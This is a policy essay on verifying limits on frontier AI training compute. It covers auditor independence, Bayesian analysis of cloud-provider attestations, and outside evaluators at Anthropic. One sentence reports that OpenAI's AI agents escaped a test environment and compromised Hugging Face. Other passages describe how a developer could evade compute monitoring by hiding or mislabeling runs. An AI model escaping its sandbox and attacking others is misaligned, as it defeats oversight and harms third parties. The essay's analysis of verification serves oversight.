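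These are allegations, but the AICPA has described a similar problem in general terms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) warns of firms that use identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across engagements. Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, said some firms were "leaning too heavily" on outside software. The AICPA now tells peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, they may compare about five engagements from different partners.

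A hyperscaler's audit is a much larger undertaking than the $6,000 to $15,000 packages that Captain Compliance says Delve sold. Ernst & Young, which audits AWS's controls and is one of Google Cloud's two auditors, also has more to lose from a scandal than a small firm. The Delve case still matters for compute attestation because a report can have the correct form even if nobody did the tests. C should therefore ask for the auditor's sample sizes, site visits and unresolved differences, and be suspicious if they look the same for every provider.

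Even honest auditors could fail for lack of expertise. An accountant can compare an invoice with a log, but may not notice that a job labeled as inference is updating weights. The profession is only starting to build this knowledge. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced what they called the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems. Fitzgerald notes that guidance on applying the SOC 2 criteria to AI components is still being developed. A compute audit would need engineers who have run large training jobs, and many of them have worked for A, B or C.

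The most basic weakness is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a violation may lose that client, and other clients may avoid a firm known for strictness. With hyperscalers, the auditor can stand to lose much more than the SOC 2 fee. Ernst & Young, for example, has also long audited the financial statements of both Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

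Professional rules limit some of these conflicts. The AICPA's ethics committee clarified its independence requirements for attestation work, effective June 15, 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) describes continuing work on how private equity and technology affect independence. These rules cover the accountant's ties to the client but don't change who pays the accountant.

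### Choosing, checking and suing the auditor

A and C could stop the audited company from choosing its own auditor. Every party would pay into a fund, and a neutral body would assign auditors at random from an approved list. Good evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were much less likely than auditors chosen and paid by the factories to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard.

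Rotating auditors is a milder remedy. US law makes the lead partners on a public company's financial audit step down after five years, and EU law generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. A new auditor has less reason to defend old conclusions. But few firms could audit a hyperscaler, and a new one would need months to learn how the hyperscaler's clusters and billing work. For compute audits, it might be better to keep the firm but change the partners who lead the audit, and have a second firm repeat part of the work each year.

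Financial audits also have an outside inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects and can fine firms that audit public companies. Its 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits with insufficient evidence than its 2024 inspections did, according to Journal of Accountancy. JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* reports that penalties in its 2025 auditing cases totaled $17.6 million, half the 2024 total but above the five-year average.

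Cleaner results could mean that inspections work, or they could reflect changes in what the inspectors looked at. But the PCAOB's inspections generally don't cover SOC 2 reports, whose quality depends mostly on peer review and state licensing boards. The parties to a compute agreement would need their own inspector, with the right to reopen an auditor's files and recount a sample of chips.

Liability could make auditors more careful, but C might find it hard to sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for negligence to everyone who might rely on their work. Many US courts still limit such claims to clients and readers the accountant knew about. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk themselves.

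C should therefore sign the engagement letter or have the report name it as an intended reader. C would also need to agree in advance on a payment for a negligent opinion, since a court would struggle to value the training C gave up because it believed the auditor. Accountants would probably insist on capping their liability. If the cap were low compared with the value of a frontier model, liability would encourage careful work but wouldn't cover C's loss.

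## Whether rival developers would accept the attestation

A damages clause would compensate C only after it had fallen behind a cheating competitor. C has to decide before then whether B's statement is a good enough reason to keep its own training small. It can't be certain either way, so it must judge how much the statement should change its mind.

### How much a clean statement should reassure C

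The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a cloud provider would judge a frontier customer correctly.

Suppose C thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A broke the limit. B sees all of A's computing and reports honestly but makes some mistakes, clearing 97 percent of customers that complied and 5 percent of those that didn't. Among 1,000 customers like A, B would clear 873 of the 900 that complied and 5 of the 100 that didn't. A clean statement from B should therefore lower C's estimate to 5 in 878, or about 0.6 percent.

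The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule:

doubt after a clean statement = violators cleared ÷ (violators cleared + compliant customers cleared)

Now suppose B sees only 40 percent of A's computing, and a forbidden run is equally likely to be in any part of it. Of the 100 violators, 40 would have used machines B can see, and B would catch 38 of them. It would clear the other 62. C's doubt would then be 62 ÷ (62 + 873), or 6.6 percent. (This assumes that B always clears a violator whose run took place elsewhere. With the usual 3 percent of false alarms, the result would be 6.5 percent.)

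Better telemetry would hardly reduce C's doubt, which would still be about 6 percent even if B never made a mistake about the machines it could see. Asking B again next month wouldn't help much either, because B still couldn't see the other 60 percent of A's computing. C would gain far more from a second witness who could see that portion.

The assumption that a run could be anywhere also overstates the value of B's statement. A knows which machines B can see, and a developer planning to cheat would use the others. If every violator did that, a clean statement would leave C's doubt at its starting level of about 10 percent.

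Suppose next that B still sees 40 percent but conceals half of the violations it finds, perhaps because it owns shares in A. It would report only 19 of the 38 and clear 81 violators in all, leaving C's doubt at 8.5 percent. If C believes, even without proof, that B would behave this way, it should discount B's statement by the same amount.

Whether these differences matter depends on what C has at stake. Suppose the agreement is worth one unit to C if A complies, but C would lose 12 units by holding back while A cheated. C should then stay in the agreement only if it thinks the chance that A is cheating is below 1 in 13, or 7.7 percent. With no evidence, C would leave. An honest statement covering 40 percent of A's computing would be barely enough for C to stay, but the same statement from a provider that C expected to conceal half of its findings would not. If the possible loss were 20 units,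 the chance of cheating would have to be below 4.8 percent, and of these witnesses only the one that saw everything would be enough.

C's initial opinion of A also matters. If C started out thinking there was a 40 percent chance that A was cheating, an honest statement covering 40 percent of A's computing would only lower that to 30 percent. Partial attestation might help sustain an agreement between companies that mostly trust each other, but it couldn't do much for companies that expect to be cheated.

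### How much an accusation should alarm C

The honest witness that sees everything would accuse 95 of the 100 violators and 27 of the 900 compliant customers, so 78 percent of its accusations would be right. The rest would be wrong, even though B is honest and seldom errs, because compliant customers outnumber violators nine to one.

That justifies an urgent investigation, but probably not C restarting its own training the same day. If five developers all complied and each received a statement every quarter, the chance of at least one false accusation within a year would be 46 percent, assuming the mistakes were independent, so an agreement that released everyone at the first accusation might not last long.

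Now suppose B also accuses one in ten of the compliant customers it would otherwise have cleared, by assuming that ambiguous workloads ran at high utilization. B would then accuse about 114 compliant customers along with the 95 violators, so any one accusation would have only a 45 percent chance of being true. This would hurt C as well as the innocent customers, because a real violator could point out that its accuser was a competitor, and C would have to admit that the accusation was more likely false than true.

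A biased accusation would still be a good reason to look more closely. Suppose an auditor with the same error rates as the honest witness then examined A, and its errors were independent of B's. C's belief should rise from 45 to 96 percent if the auditor also found a violation, and fall to about 4 percent if the auditor cleared A.

C can also adjust for B's bias if it knows the direction of that bias. A provider that accuses too readily still gives reliable clean statements, and a clean statement from the biased accuser above would again reduce C's doubt to 0.6 percent. A provider that hides half of its true alarms and half of its false ones is still right 78 percent of the time when it makes an accusation. Amazon has more reason to clear Anthropic than to accuse it, so C should take an accusation from Amazon more seriously than a clean statement.

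### What developers have said they would accept

The clearest public proposal from a developer would have outsiders do the checking from inside the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that prompted the antitrust lawsuit, proposes that every frontier company admit a team of embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He gives METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as an example of an evaluator.

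Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. In Amodei's next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. That step depends on the other companies and, in some forms, on government support.

OpenAI's response was friendly but less specific. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, but Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry police itself. OpenAI had already supported outside checks in principle. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots, but it covers tests of models, not audits of computing.

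OpenAI has also slowed down voluntarily. It paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. These actions suggest that OpenAI sees a reason for restraint, but C can't tell from them what evidence OpenAI would accept from a competitor or offer to one.

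On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether their safety controls work, and that a board committee should receive the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The controls it describes concern dangerous capabilities, alignment and unauthorized hacking, so a company could satisfy the auditor while training a model of any size.

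Google's signature is useful for C because no outside cloud company can report on most of Google's training. Google has now accepted the idea of an external auditor, though not for this purpose. Amazon and Microsoft, which hold many of the records about other developers, didn't sign.

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed writing outside evaluation into law. Its five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI as wanting to pace development too.

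Anthropic attached two promises to the November essay. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

B could help verify the delay in pretraining, because a new frontier run would occupy thousands of connected chips and should leave traces in network and power records. It would be of little use for checking the 14-day wait, because that promise depends on which model Anthropic's researchers use, and the chips could be equally busy whether or not the company kept it.

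No frontier developer appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a competing cloud company as a verifier. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published by Anthropic, suggests that Anthropic would be reluctant. It says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic, so neither could meet that standard. Either could still share invoices with an evaluator that did.

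### What Anthropic has let outsiders see

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

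METR staff had already been working inside Anthropic since August to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, benchmarks and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

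Anthropic gave METR much more access than a cloud provider could offer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning and "training compute in each domain". B would have to infer such a breakdown from telemetry, with errors.

METR has also published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These disagreements give C some reassurance, since an evaluator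 that publicly disagrees with its host is less likely to be covering for it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which include C. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information, but C would still have to accept the conclusion without seeing most of that evidence. Compute records would probably be redacted too, because Anthropic describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive.

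Comparing Anthropic's public and private reports shows what C could miss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

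B's clean statement could mislead C in the same way. B could honestly report "No run above 10²⁶ FLOP" after estimating a run at 0.98 × 10²⁶, even if that estimate could be wrong by a quarter. C should therefore ask for a separate warning whenever the estimate's margin of error includes the limit. If the agreement fixed the warning's wording, the warning would reveal little else about A.

Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could also withdraw partway through for any reason. They could redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions explicitly only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Those terms may be reasonable in exchange for voluntary access, but C would want to know about every withdrawal and every redaction that concerned the training limit.

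Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. METR's published disagreements partly answer the charge of bias, but the shortage of staff would still be a serious problem for an evaluator trying to account for hundreds of millions of chip-hours.

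Cotra raises a more basic objection to the discussion of verification, arguing that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The objection applies less to a limit on training runs, because chip-hours are much easier to measure than a system's tendency to escape. But Cotra also warns against standards that rest on opaque judgment, and C would be relying on such judgment if it received only an evaluator's conclusion.

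### Three ways to use the providers' records

C could hear from several providers directly, have them send their records to a neutral body, or rely mainly on an auditor inside A and use the providers' records to check the auditor's work. To compare these options, suppose that C starts with a 10 percent doubt, as in the earlier example, and that three providers together host 90 percent of A's computing. If the providers' combined judgment is as accurate as the single witness's, their clean statements would reduce C's doubt to 1.6 percent.

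With direct testimony, A would have to deceive several companies or win them all over. But the providers wouldn't be corroborating one another, because each would be describing different machines. Three providers could all testify honestly and still miss a run that A had divided among them. If each provider wrongly accused 3 percent of compliant customers, the chance that at least one of the three wrongly accused A would be about 9 percent.

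A neutral body could add up the parts of a divided run and apply the same assumptions about utilization to every provider. This would remove most of B's room to bias its interpretation of the records, though B could still withhold or alter them. The body could also question A privately before C heard about an alarm. Using a neutral body is the easiest of these arrangements to defend under competition law, at least with regard to data exchange.

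The body would need technical staff and the trust of every party. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Such a board might eventually receive compute records, but C could worry about political pressure on it. Any neutral body could address Cotra's objection by publishing its methods, its error rates in trials, and the share of A's computing it had seen, but not the records themselves.

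In the remaining arrangement, the auditor would work from A's logs, and the providers would only confirm how many chip-hours they had supplied. Suppose half of all violators would log a forbidden run under a false label and the other half would leave it out. An auditor who caught 95 percent of the mislabeled runs but none of the missing ones would reduce C's doubt to 5.7 percent. If the auditor could also use the three providers' invoices to catch 95 percent of the missing runs on those providers' machines, C's doubt would fall to 1.1 percent.

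| Arrangement | C's doubt if providers are honest | C's doubt if providers hide half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| Three providers testify to C | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| A neutral body reads the three providers' records | 1.6% | 1.6% if they would have hidden it by interpretation; 6.2% if they withhold the records |
| An auditor reads A's logs and checks them against the invoices | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| An auditor reads A's logs alone | 5.7% | 5.7% |

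The auditor with invoices does well because A and B would report on the same computing, so each could expose the other's omissions. The ranking depends on the auditor's skill. If the auditor caught only 70 percent of mislabeled runs, C's doubt would be 2.5 percent with honest providers, which is worse than with direct testimony. If the providers hid half of what they found, C's doubt would be 4.8 percent, still better than with direct testimony.

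This arrangement is also closest to what developers have already accepted. Anthropic has let outside evaluators see its training compute, six companies have endorsed external auditors, and providers already send their customers invoices. An auditor could use those invoices without Anthropic having to accept Google as a judge of its conduct. But most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which opened its records to a nonprofit without agreeing that a competitor could act on the findings.

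C would probably also insist on equal treatment. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Anthropic and Google couldn't exchange evidence so evenly, because an auditor at Anthropic would have invoices from several outside companies and an auditor at Google would have few. On the illustrative figures, Google's doubt about Anthropic could fall to 1.1 percent while Anthropic's doubt about Google stayed near 5.7 percent. Google could narrow that gap by letting the auditor inventory its chips.
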